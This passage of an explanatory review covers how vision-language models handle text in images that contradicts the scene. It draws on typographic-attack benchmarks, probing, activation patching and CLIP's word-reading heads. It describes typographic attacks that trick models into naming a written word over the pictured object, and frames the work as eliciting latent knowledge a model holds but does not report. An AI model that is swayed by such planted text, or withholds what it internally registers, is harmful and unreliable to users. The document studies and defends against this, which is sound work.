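# Text–image conflicts that vision-language models register internally but do not report

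## The conflict, what models say about it, and how researchers look inside

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Sometimes the words in an image contradict the rest of it, as in a photograph of a clock next to a sticky note that reads "taxi". When a user asks what the photograph shows, some VLMs answer "taxi", with no indication that the object looked like a clock.

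Two different failures could produce that answer. The model may have lost the information about the clock during processing, so that only the word remained by the end. Or its internal activations may represent the clock, the word and even the mismatch between them, while the output mentions only the word. The answer alone doesn't show which failure occurred, so researchers examine the activations.

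The clock is the opening example in *SCAM* (2025), by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, a dataset of photographs in which a written word misnames the object beside it. The word on the note, "taxi", is *rendered text* because it is part of the image's pixels. A caption or question that the user types is *prompt text*. The *visual evidence* is everything the image shows apart from its writing. When the text and the visual evidence disagree, "taxi" is a text-following answer and "clock" is an image-following answer.

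### From pixels to an answer

Most open VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches. In the LLaVA models, a widely studied open family, it divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 576 patches (24 × 24), each 14 pixels wide. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine information from different patches. By the end, the vector for a patch on the note may contain information about the whole word, and the vector for a patch on the dial may contain information about the whole clock.

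This encoder usually comes from CLIP or a related model. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its description get similar vectors. It can therefore classify an image on its own by picking the label whose vector is closest to the image's. The illustration in *SCAM* shows such a model giving the clock with the note 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock".

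The projector is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model expects. Typed text needs no such treatment. A tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a stored vector for each token. The language model then receives one long row of vectors, some from patches and some from typed tokens, and computes from it a probability for every possible next word. (A few models, Llama 3.2-Vision among them, bring in the image through extra attention layers instead. The image and the typed text still enter separately.)

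The word "taxi" on the note enters the model as part of the image. Nothing marks those pixels as writing, so the encoder has to recognise them as a word while also recognising the clock. A typed caption that reads "a photo of a taxi" skips the encoder and reaches the language model as exact text. The note can therefore conflict with the clock inside the encoder, before the language model runs, whereas a caption can conflict with the clock only where the language model combines the two. Most direct tests for an internal sign of disagreement use prompt text, so their results may not apply to the note.

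### Four things an experiment may find

With the clock photograph, an experimenter may establish any of the following:

- **The object is encoded.** The activations distinguish a clock from, say, a lamp, even with the note in place.
- **The word is encoded.** The activations distinguish a note that reads "taxi" from one that reads "bread".
- **The disagreement is encoded.** The activations distinguish notes that fit their object from notes that do not. Information of this kind is a *mismatch signal*.
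- **The disagreement is reported.** The model states, or picks an answer option that states, that text and image disagree. Only this counts as a *report*.

A model could encode both "clock" and "taxi" without ever comparing them, and it would then have no internal disagreement to report. It could also compare them and still output "taxi" without mentioning the conflict. The second case connects such experiments to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true when its ordinary outputs may not reflect it.

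### What models answer

For *SCAM*, nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The 1,162 images cover 660 objects and 206 words. The team also made two edited versions of each image. In one, they painted over the writing in the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a computer font.

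Chat models had to say what each image depicted by replying with only a letter, (a) for the object or (b) for the written word. With the blank note, every chat model chose the object more than 97% of the time. With the handwritten word, LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters fell from 97.5% to 58.4%, Gemma 3 with 12 billion from 99.1% to 52.0%, and a LLaVA built on Llama 3 to 39.5%, which is worse than guessing. Larger models were more accurate, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 84.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 91.1% and GPT-4o 96.8%. The computer font reduced accuracy about as much as the handwriting. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that warning the models not to get fooled by typographic attacks made hardly any difference.

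*SCAM* measures whether a model picks the written word or the object. It doesn't test whether the model would report that the two disagree, because (a) and (b) were the only permitted answers. All the LLaVA models in the test use the same CLIP encoder, which picks the object in only 33.9% of the images with handwriting when it classifies on its own. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA picks it in 84.9%. Its language model gets all its information about the object from the encoder, so this result suggests that the patch vectors keep a good deal of that information even when CLIP itself picks the word. A smaller LLaVA that answers "taxi" may well have received information about the clock too. In a preliminary experiment, a LLaVA trained on a sturdier encoder, whose accuracy drops about 25 points with handwriting instead of 65, did no better on *SCAM*.

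Behavioural evidence also suggests that models process the word as a word, not merely as visual clutter. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) took 600 images with misleading rendered text, a third of them from *SCAM*, and altered only the text region. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, averaged 88.9% accuracy on the clean images and 57.1% on the misleading ones. Changing the text's appearance (blur, rotation, another font, lower contrast, smaller size) raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while altering or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%.

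Misleading rendered text also sways models in ordinary scenes. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the signs in street scenes and web photographs to suggest the wrong part of the world, then had 20 models guess where each picture was taken. The median error grew from 282 km on the original photographs to 1,347 km on the edited ones. When the false text named a place with known coordinates, 6.5% to 20.1% of guesses, depending on the model, were less than 50 km from that place. The prompt requested coordinates and no reasoning, so these figures, like those from *SCAM*, show which source a model follows, not whether it would report the conflict.

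There is more evidence on whether models report conflicts when the text is in the prompt. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) pairs COCO photographs with captions that get one object or attribute wrong, such as calling a red fire hydrant yellow or sheep cows. Each pair comes with a question about the altered detail. *CLASH* sorts free-form answers into four categories: those that point out the conflict, those that follow the image, those that follow the text, and "incorrect" ones that do none of these. The multiple-choice version offers the image's answer, the caption's answer, a distractor and "Conflicting information – cannot answer". The table shows the share of the test set's 1,289 conflicts that some of the tested models flagged.

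| Model | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.0% |

*CLASH* calls this ability "spontaneous" detection, but the instructions in its supplement tell the model to answer "Conflicting information – cannot answer" if image and description contradict each other. The low scores are therefore failures to report a conflict on request, and reporting rates without the request could be lower still. The gap between the leading models of 2025 and the small open ones matters for what follows. Studying internal activations requires access to a model's weights, so most of this work uses open models, many of them among the weaker ones in this table.

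A high flagging rate can also be misleading. InstructBLIP, an older open model, flagged 63.9% of the conflicts in the multiple-choice test, far more than any other open model, but answered correctly on only about 43% of pairs with a correct caption. Part of its high flagging rate may come from a bias toward one answer option.

Popordanoska and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on some 15,000 examples, about half of them with conflicting captions. Its free-form detection rate rose from zero to 76.9%, while its accuracy on consistent pairs fell slightly, from 92.8% to 91.2%. Because the training changed the model's weights, it could have taught the model to mention conflicts it already registered or, equally, to compare images with captions in the first place. Distinguishing the two would require examining the untrained model's activations.

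*Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) used harder material, again with text in the prompt. In one task, the image shows a graph, the prompt contains a slightly altered table of its connections, and the model must say whether two nodes are connected. Other tasks pair a function's plot with a conflicting formula, or a photograph with a paragraph that reverses a spatial relation. Without any hint of a conflict, models mostly followed one source. In the paper's November 2025 version, the share of image-following answers minus the share of text-following ones ranged from +56.8 to −85.1 percentage points, depending on model and task. Models tended to follow the text on easy items and the image on hard ones.

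They then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to answer "Mismatch" if the image and text contradicted each other. Half the items contained a mismatch, so guessing would score around 50%. GPT-4o scored 87.3% on the function plots but 67.6% on the graphs. Qwen2-VL-7B scored between 49.6% and 58.5% on all five tasks, and Qwen2-VL-72B, which is ten times larger, also scored near chance on the three mathematical ones.

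A model could fail here simply because it cannot read a connection off a drawing. Another condition helps separate that problem from a fault in the comparison itself. The model solves the task once from the image alone and once from the text alone, and a third run compares the two answers. On the graphs, this raised GPT-4o's score from 67.6% to 81.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 51.5% to 73.8%, so these two models could evidently work out more from each source than they combined in a single pass. But it made no difference for Qwen2-VL-72B on the same task, and on the photographs it lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 74.6% to 41.6%.

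### How researchers look inside

The methods below all measure or change *hidden states*. A hidden state is the vector of activations for one token at one layer. The language model in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. In the clock example, every layer has one hidden state for a patch on the dial, another for a patch on the note and another for the last token of the question. Researchers often look at the last token because the model computes the first word of its answer from there.

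Information moves between tokens through *attention heads*. Each layer contains many heads. For every token, a head computes how much to take from each of the other tokens, then adds a transformed mixture of their contents to that token's hidden state. One head might let the last token of the question draw mainly on the patches of the note, carrying "taxi" towards the answer. The vision encoder also has heads, and researchers have found some in CLIP that specialise in passing on written words. A head's attention pattern is only weak evidence of what it does, because a head may attend to the note and transmit nothing that affects the answer. To test its effect, researchers have to switch it off or alter its output.

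A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property off hidden states. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state plus an offset, w·h + b, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. To probe for the clock, a researcher collects hidden states from many photographs with and without clocks, fits w and b on some of them, and measures accuracy on the rest. To probe for a mismatch, the researcher instead labels each hidden state by whether the note fits the object. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes conflicts between image and text as linearly separable features in a model's middle-to-late layers, so a linear probe can detect them there.

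A linear probe may fail to detect disagreement between an object and a word even when other linear probes can identify each of them. Suppose each photograph shows a clock or a taxi with a note that reads "clock" or "taxi", and the hidden state is just the sum of an object part and a word part. The two matching photographs together contain one clock, one taxi and one of each word, as do the two mismatching ones. Any weighted sum therefore gives both pairs the same total, so no cut-off can put both matches on one side and both mismatches on the other. If a linear probe still separates them on photographs it has not seen, the model has combined object and word in some way beyond storing them side by side.

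That argument depends on a balanced design. If a researcher trained the probe on *SCAM* alone, with handwritten notes as "mismatch" and blank notes as "no mismatch", the probe could score perfectly by detecting handwriting. To rule this out, the researcher would also need photographs of clocks with a note reading "clock". Editing a caption may also make its wording more or less usual. In *CLASH*, for example, "a man standing beside a robot" is a genuine caption, and the altered version replaces the robot with a dog. A probe might detect how usual the wording is without using the picture, so training a probe on the caption alone is a sensible check.

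Even a clean success does not show that the model uses the information. Training the probe finds a direction in the hidden state that predicts the label, but the model's later layers may ignore that direction. Failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it might be at another token or in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

The *logit lens* needs no training. A language model's output layer turns the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this same output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. Suppose, with made-up layer numbers, that at the last token of the question "clock" scores highest at layer 20 and "taxi" scores highest from layer 26 on. This would suggest that the model favoured the object before it favoured the written word. Early layers often store information in a different form, so a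 hidden state at layer 5 may contain "clock" even if the lens doesn't show it. The lens is also hard to use for detecting disagreement, because there is no one obvious word to look for. Like the probe, it doesn't show what later layers do with the information it finds.

*Activation patching* tests whether particular hidden states affect the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on the clock with the blank note and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the clock with "taxi" and replaces one or more hidden states with the saved ones during the run. If the answer switches from "taxi" to "clock", the replaced states affected it. A common measure takes the logit of "clock" minus the logit of "taxi" and calculates how much of the gap between the two runs the replacement closes, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a full return to the blank-note result. Westerhoff and colleagues recommend their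 paired photographs for activation patching because only the writing changes between them. Replacing a single token's state at a single layer can show where the decisive information is, whereas replacing all the image tokens at the first layer only swaps one photograph for the other.

Patching cannot isolate the effect of the mismatch signal. The saved states from the blank note lack the disagreement, but they also lack the word "taxi", so removing either could cause a switch to "clock". Using different photographs does not solve this. The object and the word together determine whether there is a disagreement, so a researcher cannot change it while keeping both. To test whether the signal itself matters, a researcher has to find the direction in the hidden state that the mismatch probe reads, strengthen or erase only the component along it, and check whether the answer or the rate of reports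 changes.

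## A word stuck on an object: reading heads in the CLIP image encoder

CLIP can classify images without a language model, so researchers can use it to study how the note competes with the clock inside the image encoder. In these experiments, the misleading word always appears as text in the image, and the only text input is the list of candidate labels.

### How a printed word moves the embedding

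Besides the patch vectors, CLIP's image encoder keeps one extra vector, the summary token (most papers call it the class token, or CLS). It starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches through attention, layer by layer. Its final state becomes the image's embedding, f(I). CLIP picks the label T, such as "a photo of a clock", whose own embedding g(T) has the highest cosine similarity to f(I):

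s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

Released CLIP models typically multiply these similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a small difference in similarity can produce a large difference in probability. In the opening example, the 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock" correspond to a gap of only 0.02 between the two cosine similarities.

A word can determine CLIP's choice of label without erasing the object from the embedding. Suppose, for simplicity, that "clock" and "taxi" are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and that the clock contributes 3 units along the first and the word "taxi" contributes 4 along the second. The embedding then has length 5, so its cosine is 0.6 with "clock" and 0.8 with "taxi". CLIP picks "taxi", although the embedding still contains all 3 units from the clock.

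Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described this weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) and found neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept whether an image depicts it or spells it out. Later papers call the insertion of a misleading word a typographic attack. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) used only the image encoder to match pictures of written words to photographs, such as the word "playground" to a playground scene. The encoder did far better than chance, though worse than CLIP does with typed labels.

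A printed word strongly influences CLIP's choice of label even when the labels describe something else. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted the Stroop test from psychology, printing ten colour words in ten ink colours. When word and ink clashed, CLIP chose the right label for the word ("The text says blue") 97.8% of the time, but the right label for the ink ("The text is written in red") only about 20% of the time. When scrambled letters replaced the word, about 78% of its choices matched the ink. CLIP can therefore detect the ink colour in such images, but a legible colour word overrides it. Teker and colleagues also edited the embeddings directly. Shifting them along word directions reliably changed CLIP's choice, while shifting them along colour directions had much less effect.

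### Locating the heads that carry the word

None of this identifies the parts of the encoder that put the word into the embedding. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (*Dyslexify*, 2025) looked for these parts in five CLIP models of increasing size. They overlaid each photograph in ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, with the name of a wrong class at a random position. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the summary token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word.

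The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved steeply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model. Something similar seems to happen during training. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that the ability to read text in images appears abruptly and late, whereas understanding of image content grows gradually from early on.

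Hufe and colleagues also probed before and after each component within a layer. Attention raised the accuracy of both probes, and the small per-token networks between the attention steps tended to lower it. They therefore searched among the attention heads, using a Typographic Attention Score:

T(head) = Σₓ [ Σ_{t in text} A_t(x) / Σ_t A_t(x) ]

Here A_t(x) is the attention from the summary token to patch t of image x in that head. The fraction is the share of the token's attention to patches that falls on writing, and the outer sum runs over the images. The writing was inserted at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that originally had little text, so its location was known. In the smallest model, most heads did not attend preferentially to that region. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy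 began to rise steeply only after the layers containing them.

A high score, like any attention pattern, doesn't prove that a head transmits the word. Hufe and colleagues tested this by changing how much the summary token attends to itself rather than to the patches. Its attention weights always add up to 1, and a head with nothing to pass on can put most of that weight on the summary token, which researchers call an attention sink. They set this self-attention to a chosen value α and rescaled the attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α, so that at α = 1 the head brings in nothing from the patches. Raising α in the selected heads lowered the probability of the written label, and lowering α raised it. In their example, the intervention raises the probability of "firearm" from 3.2% to 75.4% for a firearm labelled "banana". Because the intervention changes only where a few heads take their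 information from, it is good evidence that these heads carry the word from the patches to the summary token.

The defence that gives the paper its name switches such heads off. It ranks all heads by score and tries removing them in descending order, measuring accuracy on attacked and clean images each time. It skips a head if removing it doesn't improve accuracy on attacked images, and stops when clean accuracy has dropped by one percentage point or after ten skips in a row. Removing (ablating) a head means setting its contribution to the summary token to zero while leaving its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. The final selection never exceeded about a tenth of a model's heads.

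On the attacked ImageNet-100 images used for the selection, accuracy rose by more than 20 points in every model, and it fell by less than one point on the clean images. Accuracy also rose on photographs of real sticky notes. In one ViT-L model (the second-smallest size), it went from 55.5% to 61.6% on RTA-100 (1,000 photographs), from 51.1% to 65.0% on the *Disentangling* dataset (180), and from 60.0% to 69.1% on the PAINT dataset (110). The same model's accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images fell from 79.9% to 79.6%.

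### Finding the same kind of head without labels

The search in *Dyslexify* needs labelled images because it checks classification accuracy after each candidate head. It also ranks heads by attention alone, without considering their output. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limitations by using random directions.

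For each head in the last fifth of the encoder, they draw random vectors u in the space of the head's output, 16 for every dimension. Each u serves as a guess at a concept that the head might transmit. V_j is the strength of that concept in what patch j offers to the head, and F is its strength in the head's output, the attention-weighted average over all tokens. The method then asks how much F would grow if the head attended slightly more to patch j. The derivative works out as

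A_j (V_j − F)

where A_j is the head's current attention to the patch. Take a head that divides its attention equally between a patch on the note and a patch on the dial, with concept strengths of 3 and 1. F is then 2, and the attributions are 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 for the note and 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5 for the dial. Judged by attention alone, the two patches would look the same.

The method keeps only the positive attributions, averages them over text patches and over other patches, and divides the text average by the sum of the two. Most random directions correspond to nothing interpretable, but some align closely enough with a concept such as lettering to give a clear map. A head counts as lexical if its mean score is more than one standard deviation above its layer's average. The search needs 1,280 unlabelled images with text inserted at known positions and takes less than a minute on one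 GPU.

Suppressing these heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 most in ViT-H, the middle of the five model sizes, from 53.4% to 76.2%. The one-standard-deviation threshold selected 15 heads in this model. A stricter threshold selected four, and suppressing only those produced more than half of the full gain, raising accuracy to 66.5%.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, presents a second method that also needs no labels but does involve training. It fits a sparse dictionary, a large set of features of which only a few are active for any image, to each head's output. Each feature then gets a text attribution score, much like the one above, and a Clarity Score, which is the average similarity between the images that activate the feature most. A feature for Siamese cats has high clarity because its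 images resemble one another, whereas a feature for a certain string of letters has low clarity because its images have little in common except the writing. In the late layers, heads with high text attribution tended to have low clarity, so the two scores largely pick out the same reading heads.

The table gives object accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix is an older method that trains an extra token for the text encoder on labelled data. Hufe and colleagues reported the *Dyslexify* figures themselves.

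| Intervention | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 81.0 |
| Random directions | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Dictionary, Clarity Score | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 80.5 |
| Dictionary, text attribution | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
| Dictionary, Clarity Score, gated | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 81.4 |

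The ranking of the methods is less reliable than the improvement they share, because two of the benchmarks have fewer than 200 photographs each and the baselines differ between papers. The five models in the random-directions paper average 51.3% on *Disentangling* without intervention, not 45.6%, so that method's gain is about 27 points instead of 33.

The last row comes from a variant that suppresses a selected head only when its contribution to the summary token is unusually large compared with its normal size on images without text. This variant keeps most of the accuracy gain under attack and nearly all of the clean accuracy. In the largest model, the loss in clean accuracy shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4.

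These successes do not transfer well to complete VLMs. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that when their ablation protects only the summary token, the word can still reach the language model through the patch vectors. Liu and colleagues therefore zeroed the output of the selected heads for all tokens in the encoders of seven VLMs, then asked multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 70.1% to 71.7% and Gemma 3 4B from 44.4% to 46.1%, while InternVL3.5-14B stayed at 53.1%. The random-directions method had added an average of 16 to 27 points to CLIP on its own. Either the search misses many of the heads that matter for the patch vectors, or the language model can recognise the word from what the remaining heads add to those vectors.

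### Word meaning or letter shape

A head that carries "taxi" to the summary token might carry the idea of a taxi or just the look of four letters that often occurred with taxi captions. Wang and Ma (2025) argue in *Textural or Textual* that the encoder depends mostly on letter shapes. Their dataset contains pairs of synonyms that look different and pairs of words that look alike but differ in meaning. Accuracy on meaning improves in the later layers, but they attribute most of the improvement to the encoder getting better at distinguishing similar spellings. They found a clear separation by meaning only in the final block.

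Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested the link between word and object more directly. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects and applied it to pictures of the objects' names, and vice versa. If the classifier transfers, the encoder represents the written word "horse" and a photographed horse in similar ways. In a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, recognition of objects rose steeply from about 40% of the way through the layers and recognition of words from about 60%. Transfer between the two began to rise noticeably only after 90%. Encoders of similar size trained without captions recognised both objects and words but showed almost no transfer.

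They then checked whether spelling could explain the result. For 90 names they found an unrelated word one letter away, such as "house" for "horse", and computed

Δ = cos(right word, photograph) − cos(look-alike, photograph)

with all three embeddings from the image encoder. Through the early and middle layers the two similarities were about equal. In CLIP's deepest layers the right word pulled ahead, which a reliance on rough letter shape alone would not produce. The test can't distinguish understanding from a learned association between the exact letters and pictures of horses, though an association would be enough to bring the word and the object into contact.

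Spelling appears to matter more when words are compared with one another. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, rendered some 1,500 words on 96 backgrounds and found each word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space. In a small CLIP model, the nearest neighbour of "germany" was "berlin", but that of "porsche" was "porch" and that of "petrol" was "patrol". A country's capital was among its ten nearest neighbours in 55% of cases, against 1.7% in an untrained network. For 150 words that had both a synonym and a look-alike in the vocabulary (such as "flashlight" and "touch" for "torch"), the look-alike was among the ten nearest neighbours 85.3% of the time and the synonym 20.0%.

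The findings conflict less than the papers' framing suggests. CLIP's final embedding contains both spelling and meaning, but spelling has more influence on which words lie close together. Wang and Ma and Karki and colleagues agree that the meaning arrives very late. In a 32-layer encoder, the last tenth of the depth is about three layers. This lateness matters for any internal sign of conflict, because an encoder can register that "taxi" is the wrong word for a clock only if it relates the word to objects.

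### Evidence of the object survives; a comparison is another matter

Switching off a head adds no information about the clock, so if CLIP then answers "clock", the evidence for it must already have been in the encoder when CLIP was choosing the word. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of suppressing heads on a version of ImageNet-100 with realistic inserted text. Averaged over the five models, the share of images classified by their written word fell from 34% to 10%, and object accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. Guessing among the other labels cannot explain this rise, because with 100 classes it would have added almost nothing.

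The ablation results alone do not show whether information about the object was still in the final embedding or only at some earlier stage, because removing a head also changes what the later layers receive. Defense-Prefix changes only the label embeddings, so the image embedding is the same one that led CLIP to choose the written word. In Hufe and colleagues' comparison, it raised the ViT-L model's accuracy on *Disentangling* from 51.1% to 82.8%, so the object can still be recovered from the final embedding for many of these photographs. That fits the behaviour of the larger LLaVA models on *SCAM*, which often name the object when their CLIP encoder by itself would pick the word.

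But a model that never compares the word with the object would produce the same results. In the simplified calculation above, the object contributed 3 units and the word 4. Suppressing the reading heads removes the 4 units, so CLIP chooses "clock". If the note reads "clock", the same heads add their 4 units to the object's 3, and CLIP becomes more confident in that label. Nothing in this calculation represents "the word is wrong". The object and the word can compete simply because CLIP has to choose one label.

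The heads do provide a signal that an image contains writing. In the smallest model, Hufe and colleagues found that one head's total attention to patches separates images with inserted text from the originals fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the originals on which this head was active contained watermarks or copyright tags. A linear probe scored 1.0 on the same task, but it did so by detecting superficial traces of the artificial overlay, and it classified many photographs with real writing as free of text. A mismatch probe could also rely on such traces. The gated defence, too, depends on a signal for writing. It compares each head's activity with its activity on text-free images, so a correct label could trigger it as easily as a false one.

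The attacked images in *Dyslexify* can't show whether CLIP also has a mismatch signal, because every one of them bears a wrong word. Teker and colleagues' images come closer to the balanced design that a mismatch probe needs, because they show every colour word in every ink colour. However, the word matches the ink in only 10 of the 100 images, and the conflict is between a word and its own colour rather than between a word and an object.

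## Numbers printed on street photographs

A printed word can still reach a VLM's language model when researchers switch off the reading heads that Hufe and colleagues located in CLIP. The experiments in this section all use rendered text and examine what the language model does with it. In the main experiment, a street photograph has a rating printed on it, and the model has to give its own rating.

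### Where the language model reads the text

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared hidden states for photographs with and without their writing. The photographs show signs, labels and screens from a first-person viewpoint. For each one, an inpainting model painted over the text with plausible background. At every layer, they subtracted the hidden states for the edited photograph from those for the original, using 315 such pairs. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Finally, they erased the leading directions p₁, p₂, … from the hidden states while the model answered questions about new images:

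h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · pᵢ) pᵢ

If a hidden state extends 5 units along p₁, erasure subtracts those 5 units and leaves everything perpendicular to p₁ unchanged. A large fall in reading accuracy means the model relies on these directions at that layer. The table shows where single-layer erasure lowered reading accuracy the most.

| Model | Most sensitive layer | Depth | Fall in reading accuracy (points) |
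|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 6% | 75.3 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 8 | 25% | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17 | 47% | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18 | 50% | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 26 | 93% | 62.4 |

Steinberg and Gal attribute the differences to how the image enters the language model. InternVL and Phi-4 supply all visual information at the input, while the Qwen3-VL models add features from three depths of the encoder over their first three layers. This can be only part of the explanation, because the 2-billion-parameter Qwen has the same design as the larger Qwen models but has one sensitive region at layers 8 to 15 and another near the output. The most sensitive layer also depends on the kind of text. When Steinberg and Gal applied the same directions to other datasets, that layer in Qwen3-VL-4B moved from 18 to 30 on a general reading benchmark and to 4 on infographics.

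At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first component accounts for 72.9% of the variance in the differences. Two other ways of removing the text gave 71.2% and 68.4%. Painting over random boxes without text gave only 12.3%, and erasing the resulting directions had almost no effect on reading, so the method is not detecting the inpainting itself. A single direction can hardly distinguish thousands of words, so it probably reflects something all writing has in common, such as its presence, more than the words on a particular sign.

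Erasing the text directions sometimes improved counting. With three components removed at each of layers 16 to 20, Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 91.4% to 98.3% on a counting benchmark. InternVL got worse, falling from 78.9% to 69.2% with one component removed at layer 2 and to 29.2% with five. Steinberg and Gal suggest that reading competes with other visual processing in models that keep the two separate. The evidence for this is thin, because the 6.9-point gain is the best of 14 interventions, and removing only the first component at the same layers damaged reading even more while slightly lowering the counting score. Two tables in the paper are also inconsistent on several of the smaller effects. For one intervention, the first table implies a gain of 2.1 points and the second a loss of 3.5.

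Other components matter close to the output. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) printed random English words on photographs and had four VLMs transcribe them. They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head at the last token, then ranked the heads by the probability this gave the printed word. The top heads were mostly in late layers. Replacing the output of the top 10% with its average over many images left the models unable to transcribe the words. Both results could be true if the language model extracts the word in early or middle layers and copies it to the answer in late ones.

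These late heads process objects as well as writing. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers". In a smaller Qwen model, two of the heads attended to a subtitle when the prompt asked for a transcription and to a mouse when it asked which animal the image showed. For the clock with the note, the same heads might produce "clock" or "taxi", depending on where they attend.

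### Text that models recognise but do not use

A model may also read a text correctly and still fail to use it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) took 300 questions about long documents, kept only the passages needed to answer them, and rendered those passages as images. Each model answered from the original text, from the image, and from its own transcript of the image. A question counts as recognised if its correct answer appears word for word in a second, separate transcript by the same model. The *read–use gap* is accuracy from the transcript minus accuracy from the image, on recognised questions only.

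When characters were 15 pixels high, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the text for 84% of the questions. On those questions, it answered 66.4% correctly from its transcript and 55.7% from the image, a gap of 10.7 points. The six models that answer without first reasoning in words had gaps of 7.1 to 14.0 points, and larger Qwen models did no better than smaller ones. In 71% of its wrong answers, Qwen3-VL-8B gave a name or phrase that was also in its transcript, so most errors came from choosing the wrong item rather than misreading letters. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 showed no clear gap on a subset of 90 questions.

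To test whether the model read the text less well in the runs that went wrong, Shi applied the logit lens to the visual tokens (the language model's hidden states for the image patches) that depict the answer, in the same runs that produced the answers. The correct words were in the lens's top five on up to 17% of these tokens, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Other words from the same image were in the top five on about 4%.

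This rules out poorer legibility as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the model connected the right words with the question. The image comes before the question in the input, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the visual tokens' hidden states are the same whatever the question is. The position where the answer begins is more informative. The correct answer entered the top five there at some layer in 98% of the correct runs and 68% of the wrong ones. So in many failures, the model seems to have had the right answer among its candidates but output another. However, the criterion is generous, since one appearance in any of 36 layers is enough, and Shi gives no matching figure for the other names in the passage.

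Shi also blocked attention from the question and answer to the image, one layer after another, to find out when the model uses the text to answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about 81% of the effect came before layer 30, where the rendered words reach half their peak visibility under the logit lens. Shi concludes that the model takes most of the information it uses before the characters have become words. But the words may form earlier than the logit lens can detect. Feucht and colleagues combined the weights of their late heads into a modified lens that let them read words from the same model's visual tokens from the first layer on.

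The gap largely closes when a model puts the text into words. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which reasons in words before it answers, had no gap normally but had one of 11.2 points when Shi forced it to skip the reasoning. Shi also fed models edited versions of their own reasoning, which preserved most of the benefit if they still contained the answer and none otherwise. A model can therefore hold readable information that doesn't determine its answer, even when nothing contradicts that information. Shi's images contain only document text, so the results don't cover cases where text and scene disagree.

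### A rating printed on the photograph

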